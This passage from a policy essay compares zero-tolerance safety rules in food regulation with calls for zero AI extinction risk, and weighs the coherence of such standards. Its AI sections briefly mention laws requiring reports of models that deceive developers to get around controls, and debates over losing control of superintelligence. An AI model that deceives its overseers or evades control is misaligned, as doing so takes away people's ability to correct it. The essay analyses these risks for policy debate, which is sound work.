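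A manufacturer of an older food additive had more reason to be wary of testing. Abbott Laboratories sponsored the study that led to the ban on its own sweetener, cyclamate. Other companies could have concluded that such studies were a mistake, but this is speculation. The clause's effect on testing is clearest in the rules for livestock drugs, where a manufacturer gains by offering a detection method that is only just sensitive enough.

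### Rules that keep companies testing

The most direct remedy is to require testing. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could perfectly control how much companies test, it should also make them disclose everything they find. In practice, regulators know too little about each product to specify every useful test. For example, American bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last.

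Compulsory testing seems to have helped with Listeria in meat. In October 2003, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, began requiring some plants to test the surfaces that touch food. FSIS's *Control of Listeria monocytogenes in Ready-to-Eat Meat and Poultry Products* (2015) explains that the requirement applies to plants that don't treat cooked meat to kill the bacterium, but only stop it from growing or rely on cleaning alone. In FSIS's *Assessing the Effectiveness of the "Listeria monocytogenes" Interim Final Rule* (2004), a survey of inspectors found that about 59% of plants had started testing these surfaces since the rule took effect. The share of government meat samples that contained the bacterium fell from 0.76% in 2003 to 0.34% in 2013, and Farber and colleagues report that it was below 0.2% by 2017.

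More testing probably explains only part of this decline, because many plants also began treating their products in new ways. Less convincingly, FSIS also credits its policies for a drop in recalled meat from about 32 million pounds in 2002 to 55,000 pounds in 2003. A single outbreak accounted for more than 30 million pounds of the 2002 total, so most of the drop occurred because there was no similar outbreak in 2003.

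A company that must test can still choose places where it is unlikely to find a problem, so FSIS takes its own samples, and takes more of them at plants with weaker controls. Its earlier policy gave plants a reason to share their test results, because those that tested but refused to share faced extra government testing. In June 2026, FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) announced a small pilot in which inspectors will do more swabbing.

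In the model, outside testing raises *q*, the chance that somebody else finds the hazard. Genetic sequencing does the same, because investigators can match the bacteria in a patient to those in a particular food plant. Once a company expects others to find its contamination, it gains less by not looking. This may be one reason meat plants test so much despite the strict rule.

Aviation relies instead on protected reporting for mistakes that only the people involved may know about. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a crash after misunderstanding the same approach instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

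The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a national reporting system. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. The aviation agency generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports. That is good evidence that people will report their mistakes when it is safe, but it doesn't show how many crashes the system has prevented. Pilots also already know about the mistakes they report, whereas a company has to run tests to discover problems.

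A similar promise has helped with endangered species. In 1995 the government began offering "safe harbor" agreements to landowners in North Carolina, starting with the red-cockaded woodpecker. Biologists determine how many birds the land supports, and the owner agrees to maintain or improve the habitat. If more birds arrive, the owner faces no new restrictions. Hundreds of landowners have since joined and let biologists count the birds on their land.

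FSIS keeps a zero-tolerance standard for the meat people eat, but it does not punish plants for every worrying test, which gives them a chance to act on early signs of contamination. Plants can test surfaces for any kind of *Listeria*, including harmless ones, as a warning sign. After the first positive, a plant usually cleans and tests again. After a second, a plant that makes hot dogs or deli meat and relies on cleaning alone to control *Listeria* must hold back the affected food until it has fixed the problem. If the food itself contains *L. monocytogenes*, the plant may not sell it as is, but may reprocess it with a method that kills the bacterium.

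Donald Schaffner of Rutgers University told the FDA meeting that allowing a low-level positive could make a sampling plan stricter if companies took more samples in return. Suppose one inspector takes 5 packs from a batch and rejects it if any pack is contaminated, while another takes 20 and rejects the batch only if at least two are. If 10% of packs are contaminated, the first inspector rejects 41% of batches and the second rejects 61%. If 2% are contaminated, the first rejects 10% and the second rejects 6%, so the second plan catches more bad batches while rejecting fewer nearly clean ones.

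Both American agencies said in 2015 that they wanted to encourage testing for Listeria rather than deter it, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *The Perplexing Challenge of Lm Control*. The FDA was still debating its zero-tolerance policy in August 2026, at what it called the first in a series of public discussions (FDA, 2026).

The European Union has already changed its rules for banned veterinary drugs. In 2001, inspectors found 1 to 10 parts per billion of the antibiotic chloramphenicol in shrimp from Asia. European law allowed none in food, so the EU blocked imports of the shrimp, and some countries destroyed food containing the drug. *Beyond Zero Tolerance* (Hanekamp and Kwakman, 2004) criticised this approach, and Food Safety Magazine's *Regulating the Low-Level Presence of Chemicals in Foods* (2014) argues that the law still treated any detectable amount as unsafe. The magazine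 article adds that chloramphenicol also occurs naturally in some plants, so a positive test does not necessarily mean a farmer broke the law.

The EU now uses fixed action levels. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/1871* (2019), food with at least 0.15 parts per billion of chloramphenicol is illegal. Food with less may be sold, though authorities must still investigate smaller amounts as a possible sign of illegal use. The shrimp of 2001 would still be illegal, since they contained at least six times the limit. The levels can change at the next review, because the Commission must set them as low as official laboratories can reliably measure.

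The European case provides little evidence about whether companies avoid tests. Governments ran the tests that caused the crisis, and the FAO attributes the review of the rules to a shortage of medicines for farm animals, enforcement problems and trade disputes. Still, the reform shows that a regulator can investigate every finding without banning every product.

### Tests of frontier AI models

AI companies themselves still run most tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help somebody make a biological weapon. Outside groups such as METR and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also test some models, usually with the developer's cooperation.

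Some of this work is now compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. They can comply by signing a code of practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office a written safety framework. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

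California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is unclear. The fine is small compared with the value of a frontier model, so it gives developers little reason to avoid tests, but it may encourage them to promise less. The same study found that many frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

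SB 53 also avoids one way of punishing developers for looking for problems. Developers must report it as an incident if a model deceives them to get around their controls and this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, unless it happens during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. As in aviation, the law treats deliberate testing differently from an accident.

Some AI companies have shortened safety tests or published their results late. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some safety testers from months to days. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety document for it some weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI published its report on Grok 4 more than a month after releasing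 the model in July.

None of these cases shows that a zero-tolerance standard discourages AI testing, because no such standard applied. Competition is a simpler explanation, since testing takes time and rivals were releasing models quickly. The cases do show that developers decided how long to test and when to publish, so they could have responded to a stronger incentive.

The rest is inference from the model and from other industries. If a frontier model is worth $10 billion to its developer and a voluntary test has a 10% chance of leading to a ban, the expected loss from testing is $1 billion. Few safety findings would be worth that much to the company. A rule that required zero extinction risk could discourage voluntary testing even more, because almost any evidence of a dangerous ability could count as a bad finding.

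Some reasons to test apply to AI developers but not to food companies. A dangerous ability can also be valuable, such as skill at finding software flaws, so a developer may want to measure it for commercial reasons. Outsiders can also discover what a model can do once it is public, though they have much less chance of doing so while a company uses it only internally.

Regulators could require testing by forbidding a developer to use or release a model until it passed, but developers would then want tests that their models could pass. Finding out what a model can do takes skill and effort, and testers who give it too little time or the wrong tools may miss a dangerous ability, just as the food plant missed its bacteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve companies it studied scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks,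 and seven scored zero on internal audits. Those scores probably reflect a young field more than a fear of bans. But if a bad result could end a product, regulators would have good reason not to rely on the developer's own tests, and would need outside testers with access to models before release.

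## Calls for zero extinction risk from AI, 2023 to 2026

Few prominent critics of AI ask for zero extinction risk, and almost nobody does so without allowing exceptions. Many say that the present risk is far too high, or that private companies have no right to impose it on everyone else. Someone can believe both and still accept a very small risk that a government has approved.

### What campaigners ask for

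In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, a page by the campaign group ControlAI, lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. The statement did not specify how much risk would be acceptable. Governments try to reduce the risks of pandemics and nuclear war without expecting to eliminate them, so the comparisons don't suggest a standard of zero risk.

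ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence because it believes nobody could control such a system. The proposal bans an activity, so it doesn't require an acceptable probability of extinction, and ControlAI doesn't give one. Public figures backed a similar prohibition in an October 2025 statement.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley is unusually pessimistic about the size of the risk. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), "the expected outcome is human extinction" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. If that is right, almost any limit on risk, whether zero or one in a hundred, would rule out building it.

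David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks extinction could be "more likely than not". In a January 2026 essay, he called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems and wrote that other measures might reduce the risk "but not to an acceptable level" (Krueger, 2026). His wording implies that some level of risk would be acceptable, though he doesn't give a figure.

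PauseAI, a protest group, objects mainly to who is taking the risk. On its website, it lists well-known people's estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction. It then tells readers that, however high their own estimate is, they probably agree that "we should not allow AI companies to gamble with our future".

One PauseAI campaigner said in *What is the risk level below which you’d be OK with unpausing*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, that they would accept about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new version of OpenAI's GPT, "given the benefits of AI". They would accept a higher risk if there were a concrete plan to use AI against pandemics and other threats. Another participant called this "wild", because a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

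Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, would allow much less risk. He testified in December 2025 in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him saying that the human race would accept a risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", comparable to the risk from asteroids. That amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. If OpenAI released one new GPT a year, the PauseAI campaigner would accept 10,000 times as much risk as Russell.

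Koch explains in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell wants developers to prove before release that the risk of losing control of AI is below a fixed threshold. This requirement is closer to the general safety rule in the 1958 food additives law than to the Delaney Clause. His figure, which matches the risk from asteroids, is open to question. Nobody chose the asteroid risk, so it isn't obvious that people would accept an equal risk created by a company, or that they would refuse a larger one in return for large benefits.

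Russell also objects to leaving the decision to companies. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that he called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private firms play Russian roulette with everyone on earth. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette carries a 17% risk of death, so by making the comparison he also implies that the risk is large.

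### Yampolskiy's argument

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, comes closer than these campaigners to demanding zero. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) notes that cybersecurity experts try to reduce the number of successful attacks, because victims can recover, as when a bank refunds its customers after a theft. The paper argues that a single failure with superintelligence might leave no chance of recovery, so the goal has to be that "zero attacks succeed". It concludes that this goal is unachievable, because every security system eventually fails.

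*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, sets out a later version of his case from a podcast interview:

1. AI systems will keep learning and eventually modify themselves, while also dealing with malicious people.
2. Nobody gets a second chance after an extinction.
3. Developers would therefore have to create the most complex software ever written with no bugs, and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.
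4. Nobody has ever done this with complex software. Mathematical proofs can approach certainty but never reach it, especially for a system that can rewrite itself and store parts of its code elsewhere.

Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that researchers cannot find a safe design because "no such design is possible".

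The laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, but much of the case against permanent safety rests on the record of past software, so the comparison is weaker than it sounds. The argument also treats every bug as potentially fatal, though most bugs in a complex system would not kill everyone. More importantly, disaster can be unlikely even if nobody can guarantee safety. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year would not meet Yampolskiy's standard, but it would have a 99.99% chance of lasting a century without failing.

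Yampolskiy's own estimate of the risk is close to 100%. When an interviewer in Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy* asked whether he put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 99.99%, he replied, "Keep adding nines." He said he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his own. Each extra nine divides humanity's chance of survival by ten, so adding one for each new reason makes sense only if that reason would by itself make extinction 90% likely.

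Yampolskiy allows that he may be mistaken, or that people may decide not to build superintelligence. He would like them to develop narrow AI instead, such as systems that only predict how proteins fold, which he thinks could provide most of the benefits. He concedes that advanced narrow systems might become more general, and that people could misuse AI tools to cause a pandemic. He therefore applies a zero-risk standard to superintelligence but accepts some risk from AI as a whole.

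### How many people hold the literal view

*On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, makes the most explicit argument for accepting no extinction risk at all. It argues that people must refuse such risks from now on because repeated risks add up to near-certain extinction. But it would allow AI that reduced other extinction risks enough to offset its own, and it might allow the risk if the alternative were worse than extinction, such as a permanent global tyranny.

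A reader also pointed out that some extinction risk exists without AI. The essayist agreed that the right question might be whether it is reasonable to increase that risk. A rule against increasing the total risk is looser than a zero-risk standard because it permits a technology that creates some risk but prevents more.

None of these advocates holds that every probability of extinction above zero is unacceptable regardless of the alternative. Yampolskiy and the LessWrong essay come closest. Russell and the PauseAI campaigner give limits above zero, Krueger implies one, and MIRI and ControlAI argue for stopping superintelligence without naming a limit.

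### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he considered their safety work inadequate given the pressure to move quickly, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop this kind of AI.

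Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, or roughly a million times Russell's limit.

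Neither man demanded zero risk. Coxon objected to the size of the risk and to companies imposing it. Hubinger agreed about the danger but stayed in his job. Staying could be consistent with that view. Suppose he thought the risk of extinction would be 10% if Anthropic continued and 12% if it stopped and left the field to less careful competitors. He could consider 10% intolerable and still think continuing was the better choice.

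This reasoning is weak because every company can use it, and each relies on its own guess about what its competitors would do. Russell told the news agency AFP that he believes every head of a major AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone. If he is right, their willingness to continue does not show how much risk they would accept if they could all stop together.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Many people dismissed Hubinger's reply as a blunder or as an advertisement for the power of Anthropic's products, weeks before the company was due to go public. The timing made it reasonable to suspect advertising, but AI researchers and executives had been giving similar figures for years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really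 badly".

Politicians and other researchers joined in. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that without better alignment he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and that "most people could die". Days later, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Amodei called for companies and countries to cooperate on the pace of AI development and admit more outside observers. That would slow development without requiring it to be free of risk.

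The mathematician Timothy Gowers was unsure how much to worry. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he describes joining the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. On this view even a small reduction is worthwhile, whatever risk remains, which has more in common with Sweden's approach to road deaths than with a ban.

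### Whether the estimates mean anything

Hubinger's figure also drew criticism from people who thought nobody could calculate such a number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, pointed out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and that no field has a record of predicting one. He worried that the public would take "10%" from a senior researcher as an expert estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, also complained that the figure had no data behind it. Her article changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", an example of how easily such estimates change as people repeat them.

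Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objected that the danger was undefined. He treats risk as a product of the hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable the exposed thing is. Everyone is exposed in this case, but "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in a large survey on the subject, later regretted doing so for the same reason. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.

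*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Yampolskiy's 99% estimate of existential risk from AI with the view of Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, that the probability is effectively zero. It also found that experts who knew the least about AI safety worried the least. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it.

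Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has given several estimates of the risk. MIRI quotes him as advising that there is a 10% chance within 20 years and, in April 2024, as putting the risk above 50%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that by September 2026 his estimate was between 10% and 20%, and quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

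Freitas Groff (2023) tried to find a firmer basis by comparing advanced AI with things people know more about, such as corporations and the effects of human intelligence. His estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the comparisons. That range is too wide to settle much, but even the lowest estimate, spread over 47 years, is about 200 times Russell's limit.

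The 10% figure is a degree of belief, not a measurement, as the critics rightly say, and it partly reflects how little anyone knows. But the same ignorance makes it hard to show that the risk is small, so a figure of 1 in 100 million would be no easier to justify. Under Russell's proposal, a developer couldn't release a system without proving it safe. If regulators instead had to prove the danger before acting, the developer could go ahead. With so little evidence, the outcome may depend more on who has the burden of proof than on the exact limit.

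Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. They say AI systems depend on people for energy, chips and raw materials, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep humans alive until machines could run the entire economy. They argue that this would take a long time to achieve and that people could intervene at each major step.

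They also compare the case for making extinction a top priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because the punishment for not believing could be infinite. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero outweighs every other concern. This is a good objection to a literal zero-risk standard. Such a standard would forbid superintelligence even on these sceptics' estimates, since they concede that extinction is "not an impossibility". The objection is weaker against Hubinger or Russell, whose concern depends on the probability being far from negligible.

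Other critics want to focus on different harms from AI. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress or kill one another, and Richards and colleagues mention surveillance and disinformation. The dispute continued in November, when the psychologist Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguished between "AI safety and AI doom".

### What surveys reveal about the public

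Pollsters have asked how likely people think extinction is, and how seriously governments should take it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares answers from people at a Harvard talk in March 2026 with those from earlier surveys.

| Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
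| 89 people at the Harvard talk, 2026 | The same, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median about 50% before the talk and 70% after |
| 1,001 US voters, 2023 | Whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% agreed |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | The same | About 40% agreed |
| 89 people at the Harvard talk, 2026 | The same | 93% agreed before the talk and 96% after |

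The Harvard audience is a poor guide to public opinion. Its members had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, given by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and one of the study's two authors. The 2023 poll of voters is more representative but more than three years old.

Results from other polls are mixed. In Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, 61% of 1,770 US adults also thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed with the statement that it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, which closely resembles a zero-tolerance standard. But the statement was about AI in general, so people who wanted to forbid superintelligence but keep today's chatbots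 might also have disagreed.

None of these surveys included a question about what probability of extinction people would accept, so they cannot show whether the public wants zero risk. Someone who considers extinction a global priority might still accept a risk of one in a billion. People accept a small risk of disaster whenever they fly, though Axios is probably right that almost nobody would board a plane if that risk were 10%.

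### The risk developers accept without stating it

AI companies have not named an acceptable risk of extinction either. In conventional risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation decides at the planning stage how much risk is acceptable, before it analyses particular dangers. Frontier AI companies usually start with capability thresholds instead.

A threshold of this kind still implies a tolerance for risk. Suppose a model without safeguards would have a 20% chance of leading to a catastrophe within a year, and the safeguards the company's policy requires would reduce this by 95%. By releasing the model, the company accepts the remaining risk of 1% a year, even if nobody there has calculated it.

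*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also calls for companies to use risk models to show that their thresholds and safeguards keep risk below a stated tolerance. All twelve companies in the study scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. Their overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

The companies have a reasonable excuse for not stating a limit, since nobody knows how to estimate these probabilities reliably, but without one their decisions are hard to challenge. The same study found their measures against losing control of AI "vastly underdeveloped", with companies mostly describing research they hoped to do. That fits Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence. Anthropic had never set a limit on extinction risk, so his estimate of more than 10% did not put the company in breach of one.

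## Whether zero acceptable risk is coherent

A small risk of extinction becomes a large one if people take it often enough. At 1% a year, the chance of extinction within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This is the best argument for refusing all such risks, but it shows only that the risks must shrink quickly, not that each must be zero. A literal zero-risk standard is also impossible to meet, because every choice, including doing nothing, carries some chance of extinction. A few looser rules avoid this problem and keep much of the standard's appeal.

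### How repeated risks add up

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make the argument in general terms in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They consider "ruin" problems, in which a loss is permanent, as when a gambler loses everything and cannot keep playing. Someone who keeps taking the same tiny risk of ruin will eventually lose everything with probability 1. If the risk is one in ten thousand each time, the chance of ruin passes 50% after about 6,900 rounds. They conclude that people should treat "any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable".

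The LessWrong essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* gives a reason for stopping now rather than later. People who accept one risk and promise that it will be the last can make the same promise the next time.

But the yearly risk can change. Let *p*ₙ be the chance of disaster in year *n*, given survival until then. The chance of surviving *N* years is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*_N). If every *p*ₙ is below 1, the chance of surviving forever is above zero if and only if the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … is finite.

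The proof uses the fact that 1 − *p* is never more than *e*^(−*p*), so the chance of survival is at most *e* raised to minus the sum of the risks. If the sum grows without limit, that chance falls to zero. If the sum is finite, the risks after some year add up to a number *r* below 1, so the chance of surviving all of them is at least 1 − *r*. There are finitely many earlier years, each with a risk below 1, so the chance of surviving those is also above zero.

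*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks 2008) gives several examples of risks that shrink fast enough, and one closely matches the third row of this table. In every row, the risk starts at 1% and never reaches zero.

| Risk in year *n* | Chance of disaster within 100 years | Chance that disaster ever happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% divided by *n* | 5% | 100% |
| 1% × 0.9^(*n*−1) | 9.5% | 9.5% |
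| 1% divided by *n*² | 1.6% | 1.6% |

In the third row, the risk falls by a tenth each year, so the total risk over all future years is about the same as the risk from ten years at the starting rate.

The second row shows why "eventually" can mislead. Disaster is certain in the long run because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but the sum grows so slowly that the chance of disaster reaches 50% only after about 10^30 years. Over the first century, this path is safer than the one in the third row.

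Humanity probably can't survive forever, even without AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the natural risk of extinction, from causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, is below 1 in 870,000 a year. At exactly that rate, humanity would last 870,000 years on average. An extra risk of 1 in 100 million a year, the limit Stuart Russell suggested for AI, would shorten that average by about 7,500 years, or less than 1%. An extra risk of 1% a year would shorten it to about a century. Both make extinction certain eventually, but it would be strange to treat them alike.

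The essay's point about timing is also weaker than it looks. People could set a limit on total risk, say 1% for all time, and count each new risk against it. Once the total reached the limit, the case for taking one more risk would fail. A commenter on the essay makes the related point that a company might expect advanced AI to lead to lasting safety rather than to another gamble. If the company were right, taking a 5% risk once would leave the total at 5%.

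But anyone who wants an exception has a reason to promise it will be the last, so the essay is right to be suspicious of such promises. A limit of zero might be easier to defend than a limit of 1% because nobody can argue that some of the allowed risk is still unused. Even so, Congress exempted saccharin from a zero standard when enough people wanted it to.

Making the risk shrink may also be hard. Eubanks imagines someone who stores data on a hard drive with a 50% chance of failing each year, adds one more drive every year and replaces any that fail. The data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever. This works only if the drives fail independently. If a comet could destroy them all, and the chance of that never falls, the data are certain to be lost eventually. An AI that could kill everyone would be more like the comet than like a faulty drive, so many separate communities might not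 help.

### If every choice carries some risk

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, examines moral rules that no benefit can outweigh, such as an absolute duty to keep promises. One way to apply such a rule to uncertain cases, which he calls the Zero Risk Tolerance View, is to forbid any act that has any chance of breaking the rule. But a person may have forgotten a promise made years ago, so almost anything they do might break it and would therefore be forbidden.

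Extinction raises the same problem. Releasing a powerful AI model might lead to extinction, but so might banning it, if countries went to war over the ban or if the model would have helped stop a deadly pandemic. Even if these chances are extremely small, a zero-risk standard would rule out both options.

Some philosophers think a rational person should never assign zero probability to anything logically possible, because no later evidence could then change their mind. Hájek's *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003) quotes the advice to "keep the mind open, or at least ajar". On this view, no AI system could meet a zero-risk standard, because any probability of extinction from AI is a degree of belief. A chess program or a decision to build nothing would also fail the standard.

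Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are "practically of probability zero". They argue that ordinary natural risks are not ruin problems because the earth has survived billions of years of natural variation. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since nobody would be here to notice if the earth had not survived. They also give up the literal standard, because a rule that ignores risks below some level is a negligible-risk standard, even if its supporters call that level zero. Their main principle is looser still. It requires only "scientific near-certainty" that an action is safe, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes it.

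Another option is to forbid only intentional harm, because people may know their own intentions for certain even when they can't predict the results of their actions. Huemer doubts that people always have this certainty. In any case, AI developers don't intend to cause extinction, so this rule would allow everything that worries the campaigners.

### Why infinite disvalue does not help

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit could justify risking it. Pascal's wager has the same structure, but with an infinite reward for believing in God instead of an infinite loss.

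Hájek shows that Pascal's wager fails even if one accepts all its premises. Choosing belief only if a coin lands heads has the same expected value as choosing belief outright, because half of infinity is still infinity. The same is true of choosing belief only after winning the lottery. Even a person who ignores the question has some chance of becoming a believer later. Every act therefore has the same infinite expected value, and "all practical reasoning turns out to be useless".

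Infinite losses cause the same trouble. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith imagines a doctor with three medicines for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and 1 in 100 million. The doctor should obviously choose the third. If death is infinitely bad, however, all three have the same expected value, minus infinity. Likewise, if extinction is treated as infinitely bad so that people take it seriously, an AI model with a 50% chance of causing it is no worse than one with a one-in-a-billion chance, and there is no reason to make extinction less likely.

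The assumption is doubtful in any case. If natural causes would eventually end humanity, extinction now would destroy an enormous but probably finite future.

Philosophers have tried to repair the wager. George Schlesinger proposed breaking ties by choosing whichever option gives the best chance of the infinite prize. The equivalent for extinction is to choose the option that makes it least likely. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* uses ratios between utilities, which can themselves be infinite, instead of assigning each outcome its own utility. *Mixed Strategies Can’t Evade Pascal’s Wager* defends Pascal by arguing that an unbeliever can choose more than once, so someone whose coin lands tails can toss it again. That defence doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody could choose again afterwards.

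### Ranking extinction above everything else

Martin Smith proposes ranking harms instead of treating any of them as infinitely bad. Each outcome gets two numbers, one for deaths and one for lesser harms such as headaches. The second number matters only if the first is tied, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first is the same. The doctor can now rank the three medicines, because a 1% chance of death is worse than a 1 in 100 million chance.

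For extinction, this means choosing the option with the lowest probability of extinction and considering other benefits only to break ties. The rule is coherent, and people can follow it even if no option is completely safe. However, it puts even the smallest difference in extinction risk ahead of every other benefit. It would forbid an AI system that could cure cancer but would raise the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. With eight billion people alive, that increase equals 0.008 expected deaths, while the cure would save millions of lives every year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this kind of approach "implausibly fanatical".

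Smith therefore adds a threshold below which people may ignore a risk, but this can permit them to ignore every possible outcome. In a version of one of his examples, the threshold is one in a million, and one pill in a pile of two million identical painkillers is poisoned. A person who picks a pill at random has a one in two million chance of picking the poisoned one, so they may ignore that outcome. But they have the same chance of picking any other particular pill, so if they list the outcomes pill by pill, they may ignore all of them.

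Extinction scenarios can be divided up in the same way, so a threshold for extinction has to apply to their total probability. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing extinction, spread evenly over 20,000 different scenarios. Each scenario has a probability of 1 in 2 million, so a developer who compared them one at a time with a threshold of 1 in a million would ignore the entire risk.

Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that would be abnormal, not ones that are merely improbable. Picking the poisoned pill would be no more abnormal than picking any other, so nobody may ignore that outcome, however large the pile. This test is hard to apply to superintelligence because nobody knows what its normal behaviour would be.

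### How strict a limit finite stakes can justify

Weighing finite costs and benefits can produce a strict limit on risk without infinite or ranked values, but it does not guarantee one. Suppose advanced AI would make the future *g* times as valuable as it would otherwise be, unless it caused extinction. Someone who maximised expected value would accept any risk of extinction up to 1 − 1/*g*. That limit would be about 9% if AI made the future 10% better, and 50% if AI made it twice as good. Many people would find such limits outrageous, which helps to explain the appeal of an absolute rule.

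The limit on acceptable risk is lower if extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who weighs faster growth from transformative AI against the risk of extinction. The result depends largely on a measure of risk aversion, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. If this measure is above 1, even unlimited consumption has limited value, so the planner tolerates very little extinction risk however much AI speeds up growth. Faster growth can justify a larger risk only if the measure is around 1 or lower.

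Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can therefore come close to zero tolerance, but this depends on what AI would provide. People might value doubling their lifespan more than doubling their income, so a planner who expected AI to cure most diseases might accept a higher risk.

### When two permitted risks add up to a forbidden one

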